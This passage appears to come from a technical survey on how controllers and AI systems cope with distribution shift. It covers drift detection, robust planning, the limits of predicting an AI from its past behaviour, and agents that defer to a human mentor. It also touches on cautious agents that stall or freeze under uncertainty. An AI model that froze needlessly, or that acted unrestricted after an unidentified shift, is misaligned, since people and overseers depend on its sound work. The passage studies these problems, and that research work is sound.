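Dependence between years is a bigger problem. In the same test, a correlation of 0.5 between successive observations reduced the time between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. The usual remedy is to fit a time-series model to the old data and run the test on the model's errors, which are roughly independent. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) reports that Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998 and found that, under suitable conditions, the cumulative-sum test is still the best when false alarms must be rare. Detection still takes longer, because each year's data partly repeats the previous year's. If the reservoir's inflows had a year-to-year correlation of 0.5, each year would give only a third as much information about a fall to 90. With one false alarm per century, the detection delay would then rise from 15 years to about 27.

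Simple correlation between neighbouring years fades quickly, but correlation like that in the Nile record fades slowly, which causes the same problem for tests run as data arrive as for tests on fixed records. Ignoring this slow-fading correlation can lead to frequent false alarms, as *Network-wide Statistical Modeling and Prediction of Computer Traffic* (2010) explains for internet traffic, but allowing for it makes small shifts very hard to detect.

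Average delay may also be the wrong thing to minimise. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), it can mislead when a change is temporary and an alarm is of little use once the change has ended. For example, a test with a short average delay can still miss a ten-year drought by raising the alarm only after the drought is over.

### Tests that need no model of the new regime

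Betting tests do not require a probability density for the new regime, which often nobody can write down. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each observation, bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and the gambler should not expect a profit, so large winnings are evidence against it.

As long as nothing has changed, the gambler's wealth is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that if a martingale starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long the test runs. The cumulative-sum test has no such guarantee, because a false alarm is certain to come eventually. If its false alarms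 are a century apart on average, the chance of one in the first 50 years is more than a third.

Conformal test martingales are a way to construct fair bets without knowing the data's distribution. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain how they work for a model that makes predictions. Each new case gets a score for how strange it is, such as the gap between the prediction and the outcome. The case's p-value is the share of all scores so far that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If the new error is the fifth largest of 100, the p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05. As long as the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the p-values are independent and any value between 0 and 1 is as likely as any other. The gambler bets on the next p-value, p, and the wealth is multiplied by

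1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1.

A gambler who expects large errors chooses −1. A p-value of 0.1 then multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1. In practice, the method splits the wealth among several betting strategies because nobody knows beforehand which will make money.

This generality makes detection slower. No single bet can multiply the wealth by more than 1.5, so going from 1 to 100 takes at least 12 observations, even if every new case is the strangest so far. At the reservoir, it would therefore take at least 12 years to detect a fall to 60, which Page's cumulative-sum test would catch in two. Bolder bets could be faster. Prinster and colleagues also offer a version that replaces the lifetime guarantee with a minimum average time between false alarms. It uses the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure,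 which is related to Page's test but adds up the evidence for every possible starting date of the shift instead of using only the strongest.

These tests still assume that data from the old regime are exchangeable, which is a stricter condition than stationarity. In a stationary river with a long memory, a run of dry years is more probable than the same years scattered among wet ones, so the order of the data matters. A conformal test martingale could raise an alarm on such a river even if its climate had never changed, and the 1% limit would not apply.

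### Detecting harmful shifts

An operator may not want an alarm for every shift. If the reservoir's mean rose to 110, a commitment of 80 units would fail in about 7 years out of 100 instead of 16. A sensitive test for any change would eventually detect this rise, even though it doesn't harm the farmers. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022), Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed monitoring the model's risk, meaning its average loss, and raising an alarm only on strong evidence that the risk has risen by more than a set tolerance. Someone has to define the loss first. If the river became wetter, a loss that counts only shortfalls would fall, while one that also counts usable water that the farmers didn't get would rise.

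Watching for harm directly can be a slow way to detect a change. If the failure rate rises from 16% to 31% and the operator records only whether each year brought a shortfall, those records provide about 0.07 units of information a year, compared with 0.125 from the full inflow readings. Lorden's formula then gives a detection delay of 66 years instead of 37.

The WATCH method of Prinster and colleagues is designed to ignore harmless shifts without waiting for losses to build up. It runs two betting tests at once. One monitors only the inputs, and when it detects a shift, the method starts to reweight the old cases to match the new mix of inputs. The main test then checks whether the model's errors are still normal for that mix. If only the input test reacts, the shift is mild and the method has adapted to it. If both react, Prinster and colleagues diagnose an input shift too extreme to adapt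 to. If only the main test reacts, they diagnose concept shift. The diagnosis is less reliable when both kinds of shift happen together, because both tests would react then too.

In one experiment on medical-spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The change did not make the predictions less reliable, but a standard conformal test still raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. In another experiment, they brightened a growing share of the test images. The standard test reacted to even a very mild version, while WATCH raised an alarm only at the most severe level.

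They also measured how many observations each method needed to detect harmful concept shifts on three datasets. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm held to 1%, WATCH needed 116, 190 and 173 on average, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needed 537, 603 and 803. With the weaker guarantee of 20,000 observations between false alarms, WATCH needed 102, 156 and 143, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needed 111, 154 and 193. Most of WATCH's speed advantage over that method therefore depends on the stricter guarantee. The standard conformal test was as fast as WATCH in both comparisons, so the reweighting prevents needless alarms but does not speed up detection.

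The main theorem in the first four versions of the paper was wrong because it omitted a condition. Each observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the omission after using the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory while preparing the fifth version. The correction does not affect their experiments, but the corrected theorem does not cover a river in which next year's inflow depends more on last year's than on one from a century ago.

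All these methods require data on how the predictions turned out. In 2024, Amoukou and colleagues adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach for cases in which the operator never learns the true outcomes and has to estimate the model's errors. However, an estimate made from the inputs alone cannot reveal a change that doesn't affect the inputs.

### Out-of-distribution detectors

Engineers often want a warning about a single input before the controller acts on it. An out-of-distribution detector is designed to flag inputs unlike the training data. Some detectors measure how far a new input lies from the training examples. Others use a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar inputs, and flag the inputs it rebuilds badly. A third kind treats low confidence in the controller's own model as a warning. In their 2025 review, Hodge and colleagues divide detectors into filters, which are part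 of the model, and wrappers, which are separate programs around it. Filters need less computation, but how well they work depends closely on the model they check.

The review finds many techniques but little proof that they make systems safe. Researchers have done only limited work on verifying detectors in safety-critical settings, and there are few standard benchmarks outside image analysis. In one comparison that Hodge and colleagues cite, no scoring method came out ahead on all datasets and models, and the best overall simply used the classifier's highest output probability. Detectors have most trouble with inputs that look much like the training data but mean something different. Large pretrained models are hard to evaluate because their training data may have included the supposedly unfamiliar test cases. Few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and fewer still give the worst-case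 time, which the designer of a fast-moving robot would need to know.

Hodge and colleagues also criticise authors who treat "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe". In their example, a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should be able to work under a black one, but a neural network may become very uncertain there. A controller can also fail on an input well inside its training range. High accuracy does not prove safety either. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar and a detector classifies 99% of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs correctly, only about one alarm in eleven is real. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it, but they consider missed cases the more important error in safety-critical uses.

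Checking inputs one at a time also misses shifts in which every input is ordinary. Inflows of 75, 90 and 105 were all common in the reservoir's old regime, so only the accumulated record shows that the average has fallen. A controller therefore needs both a detector for strange single inputs and a test that adds up evidence over time. Hodge and colleagues accordingly ask for monitoring over several time-frames.

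### Why controllers are a hard case

The mathematics is simplest when an observer learns each outcome of a process immediately and does not affect the process, but these conditions rarely both hold for a controller.

Some changes do not affect the inputs a detector monitors. For example, if warmer soil absorbs more meltwater but snowfall stays the same, the snow measurements have the same distribution before and after the change. Each measurement then carries no information about the change, and the detection delay in Lorden's formula is infinite. No detector that uses only snow measurements can do better than chance.

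Testing the prediction errors solves this problem and can be faster than testing raw inflows. If snow depth explains three quarters of the variance in inflow, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20. With one false alarm per century, the delay in detecting a drop of 10 units then falls from 15 years to about six. Hodge and colleagues describe detectors for learned agents that use the same idea. These detectors learn to predict the next state of the environment from the present state and the chosen action, then compare the prediction with what follows. This can give a usable signal to an agent trained without labelled examples, because the next state shows whether the prediction was right.

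The outcome that matters may arrive long after the next state, though. The reservoir controller commits in spring, months before the year's inflow is known. If a clinic's program recommends treatments whose success shows only after two years, it will keep recommending them for two years after a shift before the first evidence of failure appears. The detection delay is added to those two years. The clinic could monitor an earlier sign, such as a blood test, but this helps only if the sign still predicts the outcome after the shift.

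The controller's actions also change the data that the test relies on. If the mean falls to 90 and the controller cuts its commitment to 70 for some other reason, shortfalls stay at 16 in 100, and a test that counts them does not detect the change. A new policy can also cause a false alarm by taking the controller into situations missing from the old data, which sets off an input test although the world is the same. Actions can hide outcomes too. If a program sends only high-risk patients for a scan, its data will not include the illness it missed in the others. Because each action depends on what the controller has just observed, the order of the data matters, so the standard guarantees for betting tests may no longer hold.

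An operator can avoid much of this by testing for changes in something the controller cannot influence, such as the river's flow upstream of the dam. But the test then misses every change the controller itself causes. For example, the inflow readings would never show that farmers had replaced their annual crops with orchards.

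## Mathematical results on limiting action under an uncertain model

A controller has to act both before an alarm signals that conditions have changed and afterwards, when it has little data about the new conditions. It can keep learning from its own actions and accept some losses, or it can limit itself to actions that would work tolerably well under every model that might be true. Mathematicians have worked out what each approach can guarantee.

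### Learning while conditions change

The simplest version of the learning problem is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, a learner picks one of K options and sees only that option's reward. For example, a traffic controller might choose between two signal plans each day and observe the queues only under the plan it chose. The learner's regret is the reward it missed by not always choosing the best option. If the average reward of each option never changes, good methods keep the total regret over T rounds to about √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

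Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the averages change. They measure regret against an imaginary "dynamic oracle" that knows the best option in every round. To limit the change, they take the largest move in any option's average from each round to the next, and require these moves to add up to no more than a budget V. With rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that no learner can guarantee a regret below a constant times

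(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

and they constructed a learner that comes close to this limit.

The proof divides the rounds into equal blocks. At the start of each block, a randomly chosen option becomes slightly better than the rest. If its advantage is about one divided by the square root of the block's length, the learner cannot reliably identify that option before the block ends, and what it learned in earlier blocks does not help. Shorter blocks allow a larger advantage, and so a larger loss, but they use up the budget faster. The formula describes the shortest blocks that the budget allows.

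Dividing by T gives an average loss per round of about (KV/T)^(1/3). With two options and a total change of 1, this is 0.13 over 1,000 rounds and 0.013 over a million, ignoring the constant factor. But if the averages keep moving by 0.001 a round, V grows along with T, and the average loss stays at 0.13 however long the learner runs. If they move by 0.1 a round, the formula gives nearly 0.6, which guarantees very little because rewards only range from 0 to 1.

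Besbes and colleagues' learner requires the value of V in advance. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, removed this requirement with a method called MASTER. It runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm for different lengths of time, so that short runs detect large changes quickly and long runs detect small ones. Its regret is at most about the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where L is the number of regimes, which MASTER doesn't require in advance either.

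Bounds like these describe how regret grows in very long runs. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) found that MASTER's change detection has no effect in runs of up to at least 1.24 billion rounds, so it does about as well as a learner that restarts at random. A traffic controller that makes one decision a minute would take more than 2,300 years to make that many decisions. Learners with purpose-built change detectors from the same family as Page's cumulative-sum test did better in the experiments. But the guarantees for such learners usually assume that the changes are detectable, as *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) points out.

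Suppose a learner needs only an option that is good enough, and one always exists. If the world doesn't change, the learner's total shortfall can stay below a fixed limit forever. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that a single change is enough to rule this out in general. With L regimes, where L is at least two, the best achievable shortfall over T steps grows in proportion to L log T.

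### The assumption that mistakes are recoverable

In a bandit problem, today's choice does not affect tomorrow's options. Most controllers face a harder problem, which theorists model as a Markov decision process. It consists of a list of possible situations, called states, the actions available in each, the reward for each action, and the probabilities of the next state. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, gave the rewards and the transition probabilities separate budgets for change, B₁ and B₂, and found a learner whose regret is at most about

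D (B₁ + B₂)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4).

S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. D, the diameter, is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest.

The bound holds only if D is finite, meaning the controller can always get back to where it was. If a dry year kills the reservoir's orchards and nothing can bring them back, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Wei and Luo's results for decision processes that run without end have the same condition. A better learning algorithm cannot remove this condition, because without prior information about a state it cannot leave, it may have to enter that state to discover this.

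These learners also take risks on purpose. Cheung and colleagues' method is "optimistic", meaning it considers all the models that fit recent data and acts on the most favourable. They had to widen that range of models because data gathered at different dates can combine to misrepresent how hard some states are to reach. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) counts forced exploration, the actions a learner takes only to check its options, as one of three sources of regret, along with detection delay and relearning after each alarm. A bad experiment by a traffic controller causes a morning of queues, but if a reservoir controller committed 110 units as an experiment, the orchards it supplies could be lost.

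Little theory of this kind exists for agents that adapt by reading their own recent history, as language models can. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) explains that most results assume all the examples an agent reads come from one consistent task, but after a shift, some examples are out of date and contradict the rest.

### Choosing the best worst case

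A robust decision process does without experiments. Its designer replaces the single model with an ambiguity set, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The controller then looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of [ min over P in the set of V(π, P) ],

where V(π, P) is the total reward that π would earn on average if P were the true model.

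Suppose the reservoir earns 1 for each unit it commits and loses 5 for each unit it then fails to deliver. Suppose also, for now, that every year brings exactly the mean inflow, which may be anything from 100 − r to 100. The worst case is an inflow of 100 − r. Each unit committed up to that level adds 1 to the guaranteed payoff, and each unit beyond it reduces the guaranteed payoff by 4. The best guaranteed commitment is therefore 100 − r, which rises from 80 to 95 as r shrinks from 20 to 5. If inflow also varies from year to year, both figures fall by about 17 units, to 63 and 78, because the best commitment is then one that produces a shortfall in one year out of five.

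The value of r can come from the records. If the last 25 years averaged 100 and the years are independent, an r of about 7 gives a set that contains the true mean 95% of the time. If the river has the Nile's long memory, the same confidence needs an r of about 20. (Planners who use info-gap analysis turn the question round and find how large r can grow before a plan fails.)

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) explains that if such a set contains the truth with a probability of at least 95%, the worst-case choice earns at least its worst-case value with the same probability. For example, when the mean is 100, the inflow exceeds 67 units in 95 years out of 100, so a commitment of 67 earns 67 in at least that share of years. No other commitment guarantees more at that level of confidence, so planning for the worst case over a well-chosen set loses nothing if the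 only goal is to maximize the guaranteed value. But the usual ways to build such a set from data assume independent observations from one unchanging distribution, and a shift breaks that assumption.

The designer also has to decide how to measure the distance between models. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appears in Lorden's formula for detection delay. It is infinite whenever a model allows something that the original model rules out, so the set of models within any finite radius of the original includes no such model. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how much probability has to move and how far. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, compared the two on a walk past a cliff in which the original model gave a fall zero probability. With the same radius, the worst-case value was −3.4 under the Kullback–Leibler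 divergence and −345 under the Wasserstein distance. A controller trained on records without a catastrophe could easily have a model that rules one out.

### Sets that shrink and widen

A controller with a fixed ambiguity set stays equally cautious however much evidence it collects. Several recent methods shrink the set as evidence comes in. Ganguly and Křetínský give the agent a list of possible types of environment and a probability for each. The radius of the set is proportional to the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. With two types, the entropy is 0.69 at even odds and 0.06 when the agent is 99% sure of one. They proved that the resulting value is always between the value for a planner whose set never shrinks and the average value with full knowledge.

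In their example, an agent crosses a bridge. It loses 1 point for sprinting, 20 for crawling and 1,000 for falling, and gains 100 for reaching the far side. Sprinting is safe on a benign bridge but always ends in a fall on an adversarial one. The agent crawls until it is about 98.3% sure that the bridge is benign. An agent that simply maximised its expected reward would switch at the same point, because sprinting is worth 1,100p − 1,001 on average, where p is the probability that the bridge is benign, and crawling is always worth 80. In this example, the extra caution lowers the agent's estimate of its reward without changing what it does.

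*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) presents a similar method for uncrewed aircraft that watch an area where hostile radar may be active. The aircraft starts with a list of threat types, plans for the worst of them, and removes types from the list as its observations make them implausible. In simulations, it earned more reward and had fewer exposures to enemy sensors than both a planner that used a single model and one that never shortened its list.

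Both methods require that the true type is on the list and never changes. The second condition is a serious limitation after a shift. Suppose a reservoir controller compares a mean of 100 with a mean of 90, starting from even odds, and assumes that the true mean never changes. On average, each year in the old regime adds 0.125 units of evidence for 100, and each year in the new regime removes the same amount. After 25 years at 100, the controller gives the lower mean a probability of about 4%. If the mean then falls to 90, the controller needs another 25 years on average to return to even odds, and after a century at 100 it would need a century. Page's test avoids this buildup of old evidence by resetting its score to zero, so it can raise the alarm in about 15 years.

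A controller can combine the two by widening its set whenever a separate test raises an alarm. With n years of data from the new regime, a 95% set needs an r of about 33/√n, measured from the new average, which is 16 units after four years and about 7 after 25. The years leading up to the alarm are a biased sample, because a run of dry years triggers it.

The controller is most exposed just before the alarm, when its set is smallest. Suppose r has shrunk to 5 and the mean falls to 90, with the yearly variation again left out of the payoffs. A commitment of 95, which should have guaranteed 95 a year, now earns 70, while the cautious commitment of 80 would have earned 80. A designer who expects shifts should therefore set a lower limit on r, however long the old regime has lasted. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) deals with drift directly by using an ambiguity set meant to contain the next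 period's distribution, which may differ from all earlier ones.

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, trained one model to place the centre of an ambiguity set and another to determine its radius, then tested them on problems that included shifts and stock-ordering decisions much like the reservoir's. The learned sets could be more reliable than standard ones, but they were not always smaller and did not always lead to better decisions.

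### When the objective is out of date

A shift can also make the controller's objective wrong. The penalty of 5 per undelivered unit may have suited annual crops, but the designer chose it before there were any orchards. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a controller should treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training conditions. They assume that a designer is more likely to write down a reward the better the behaviour it produces in training, as judged by the true reward:

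P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training).

A large β means that the designer rarely makes mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that would have led to the same behaviour in training remain equally plausible, even if they differ on everything the training left out. Because the records contain no orchards, a penalty of 50 for failing an orchard fits the designer's choice as well as a penalty of 5. But at a mean of 100, the best commitment is about 83 units with a penalty of 5 and about 59 with a penalty of 50.

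The researchers tested the idea on simulated maps. The designer's reward covered dirt, grass and a target, but lava covered about 5% of the squares on the test maps. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. The new method sampled plausible rewards and planned for the worst of them, which kept the robot off the lava in the simple versions of the task, where it could sense each terrain directly. The method did less well when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known terrains. It then had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which have no simple linear relation to the robot's raw sensor readings. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidate rewards.

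### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted an agent that avoids disasters its designers never thought to describe. Their agent starts with a very large collection of world-models, each with a probability, and does the following at every step:

1. Update the probabilities to fit everything that has happened so far.
2. Take the most probable models until together they hold more than a share β of the probability, such as 95%.
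3. Find the policy with the best worst case among those models.
4. Follow it, or let a trusted mentor choose the action if the mentor might do much better or if every action has a worst case of zero.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model more than against the truth, since the two agree on everything seen so far. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays in the set, and any action that would cause E has a worst case of zero. The agent then picks something else or leaves the choice to the mentor. The probability that it never causes E on its own is at least

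1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the starting probability of the model that predicts zero reward after E.

The guarantee requires a great deal of pessimism. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999999. The theorem also covers one event at a time, and events that take a more complicated model to describe tend to have a smaller w. This limit is necessary because every day is unprecedented in some respect, and an agent that avoided everything new could not act at all.

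Unlike the learners with regret bounds, this agent does not need a world without traps. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general, and they prove a weaker guarantee that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost never needs to ask. They do not say how long this takes. The theorems show that an agent can in principle be both cautious and competent, but they assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and nobody could run the full calculation except with a very simple collection of models.

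### Predicting a controller after a shift

Operators might hope to skip all this if a controller has a long record of good decisions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how far such a record can support predictions. They generously assume that the AI system always chooses what it believes is best, that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the training environment, and that an observer can see all its decisions there and their results.

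In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Among past patients, 40% do well on the first treatment and 60% on the second. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two models of the disease fit the past data equally well. Under one, 20% of the new patients would do well on the first treatment and 80% on the second. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer cannot know which model the AI has learned, so cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

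They proved for the extreme case that if the AI learns that some part of the world has changed, but not how, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any decision. If the exact change is known, past behaviour sometimes rules out a decision, especially if the new condition was already common in training. Data from several environments or on the new population can narrow the possibilities further. But when the example's patients became older and the share with high blood pressure rose from 40% to a known 90%, the researchers' test could not exclude either treatment.

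The theorem covers only what can be inferred from a controller's behaviour. Engineers who can inspect the controller's internal model, or simulate its response to a particular change, have further evidence, but they have to think of the change first. A good record is therefore weak support for leaving a controller unrestricted after a shift that nobody has identified.

### The cost of caution

The main objection to worst-case planning is that it wastes value. If the reservoir's mean is still 100, committing only 80 gives up 20 units a year for unnecessary protection. With a large enough ambiguity set, the controller ignores probabilities altogether. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) shows that, for sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this happens once the radius reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest positive probability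 in the original model. The worst model in the set then puts all its probability on the worst possible next state. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1%, that radius is 4.6. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experimental study in which pessimism this extreme did more harm than good.

Caution can also make a controller repeat past actions when conditions call for new ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one common way to train cautious policies from old records amounts to assuming that every action missing from the records earns the lowest possible reward. If the reservoir's operators never committed less than 75 units, such a controller would not go down to 70 after the mean fell to 90, although 70 is the safer choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold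 just as it avoids lava. If its designer has it compare its options with standing still, it may stop moving when it is very unsure of the reward. In their trials, the robot did better when it compared its options with typical behaviour in training.

One reply is to minimise the largest possible regret instead of maximising the worst payoff. When r is 20, this raises the reservoir's commitment from 80 to 84, and the payoff is then 16 below the best possible whether the mean is 100 or 80. The increase is modest because a shortfall reduces the payoff much more than unused water does. Another reply is to prepare several policies in advance and switch between them as evidence accumulates, which *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls an adaptive policy portfolio. A reservoir could keep one policy for each plausible range of inflows, and its engineers could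 check them all before they were needed.

The most common reply is that caution is temporary, since the set shrinks as the controller learns. This is true for the reservoir, where the gauge measures the inflow whatever the controller commits, but not for the agent on the bridge. Crawling gets the agent across either kind of bridge, so only sprinting can reveal which kind it is on. Ganguly and Křetínský's proof that the agent eventually acts as if fully informed assumes that it keeps taking informative actions, which here means risking the fall. An agent in that position will crawl forever unless the information comes from elsewhere, such as a mentor or a separate sensor.

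Information takes time to accumulate, even when collecting it requires no sacrifice. If the reservoir's regimes last only ten years each, r never falls below about 10 units, even if the controller learns of every change immediately. The farmers give up those 10 units every year, however well the controller is designed.

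## Mathematical results on asking a human

A person who understands the new conditions can give a controller information it could otherwise get only by taking a risk. Researchers call it deferral when a controller passes a decision to a person instead of acting. But asking takes people's time, and people make mistakes, so a controller needs a rule for when to ask.

### When a question is worth its cost

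A simple rule is to ask when the expected harm that asking would prevent exceeds the cost of asking. If an action has a probability p of causing a loss L, the person misses a bad action with probability e, and a question costs c, asking pays when

p × L × (1 − e) > c.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, which is an expected loss of 10, and asking a person adds a loss of 5. A person who errs 20% of the time prevents 8 of the 10, so the controller should ask. A person who errs 60% of the time prevents only 4, so the controller should act without asking, as it should whenever the error rate is above the break-even point of 50%.

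People also block harmless actions. If each harmless action is worth 10 and the person wrongly blocks a fifth of them, the benefit of asking falls from 8 to about 6, which is still enough to justify asking. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) generalizes the rule to several experts. For each expert, the rule adds the expected loss from that expert's errors to a consultation fee, and the best choice is the expert with the lowest total.

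Asking a human also causes delay. A reservoir controller that makes one decision a year can wait a week for an answer, but a traffic-light controller has to keep the lights running in the meantime. It therefore needs a fallback, which is a simple action that its engineers have already judged safe, such as a fixed signal plan.

The rule's main weakness after a shift is that the controller estimates p from past data. Suppose its estimate is 0.5% but the true chance has risen to 3%. It then calculates that asking the more reliable person would prevent a loss of only 4, when the true figure is 24, so it does not ask.

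### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

An agent can instead decide whether to ask based on how unfamiliar the situation is. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that sees an input in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, in that round. The agent never observes these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

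Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of surviving every round. This is a demanding measure, since an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving every round minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues wanted this regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grew, while the agent asked the mentor in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

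They first proved that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, any agent whose share of rounds spent asking questions shrinks to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections and has to guess there. Even if a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is less than 1 in 70,000.

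The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless. (The exact condition uses two standard measures of complexity, the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also not be too concentrated.) The agent then works as follows:

1. It gives a weight to each policy the mentor might have, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers.
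2. It picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks up the action this policy recommends.
3. It searches its earlier questions for a similar input to which the mentor answered with that action.
4. If it finds one, it takes the action. If not, it asks.

The algorithm also occasionally asks the human at random, to keep learning. The weights limit how many mistakes it makes, and the search limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of rounds grows, both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

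The search is useful only if similar situations call for similar actions, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If x is the present input, x′ an earlier one and μ(x, a) the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a, then

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where L is now a constant that says how quickly an answer loses its value with distance. For example, suppose L is 0.001 per centimetre of snow and the mentor approved a commitment at a depth of 200 cm. The same commitment at 203 cm then adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the risk.

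### Irreversible dynamics

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where the agent cannot return from some states. The paper illustrates the danger of trial and error with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell").

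Regret here compares the rewards that the mentor and the agent each earn on their own paths from the same starting state. Some earlier definitions measured only how well an agent did from the state it had reached, so an agent in Hell counted as a success because no better action was available to it.

The proof has three steps. The first converts an algorithm that receives the right answer in every round into one that receives it only when it asks. The second prevents catastrophes by having the algorithm also ask about unfamiliar states. The third shows that an algorithm able to avoid catastrophe in every problem of this kind must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. Over T rounds, its regret in rewards is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem. The average regret per round and the share of rounds in which it asks therefore both approach zero as T grows. Unlike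 the bounds for trial-and-error learners, this one does not require that the agent can always return to an earlier state.

The number of questions can still be very large. If n numbers describe the agent's situation, it grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Ignoring constant factors, the agent asks in about 3% of rounds over a million rounds if n is 1 and about 53% if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues accept that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with past data could reduce the number of questions.

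### What a shift does to the guarantees

These results still hold under some shifts. One version of the theorems covers covariate shift because it allows inputs to come in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. If a winter brings far less snow than any before it, the agent has no similar case on record, so it asks a human. The agent asks more questions under such a shift.

Both papers assume that the mentor's policy is a fixed function of the input, and concept shift violates this assumption. Suppose the mentor approved a commitment of 80 units at a certain snow depth, and warmer soil later lowers the safe commitment at that depth to 70. A good mentor would now answer 70, but the agent finds an exact match in its records and commits 80. Its occasional random questions would bring in the new answer, but the algorithm gives old answers as much weight as new ones. The 2025 result also assumes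 that the probabilities of moving between states never change.

Adding soil temperature to the agent's inputs would make the new situation look unfamiliar, but someone would have to know beforehand that soil temperature matters. The 2025 paper compares this requirement to needing a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. An operator could also delete the old answers when a separate test detects a shift, but the agent would then have to ask about everything again.

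All the guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. An engineer who spent thirty years on the old river may also recommend 80 units, and the agent would then have zero regret even as the orchards died. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

### The off-switch game

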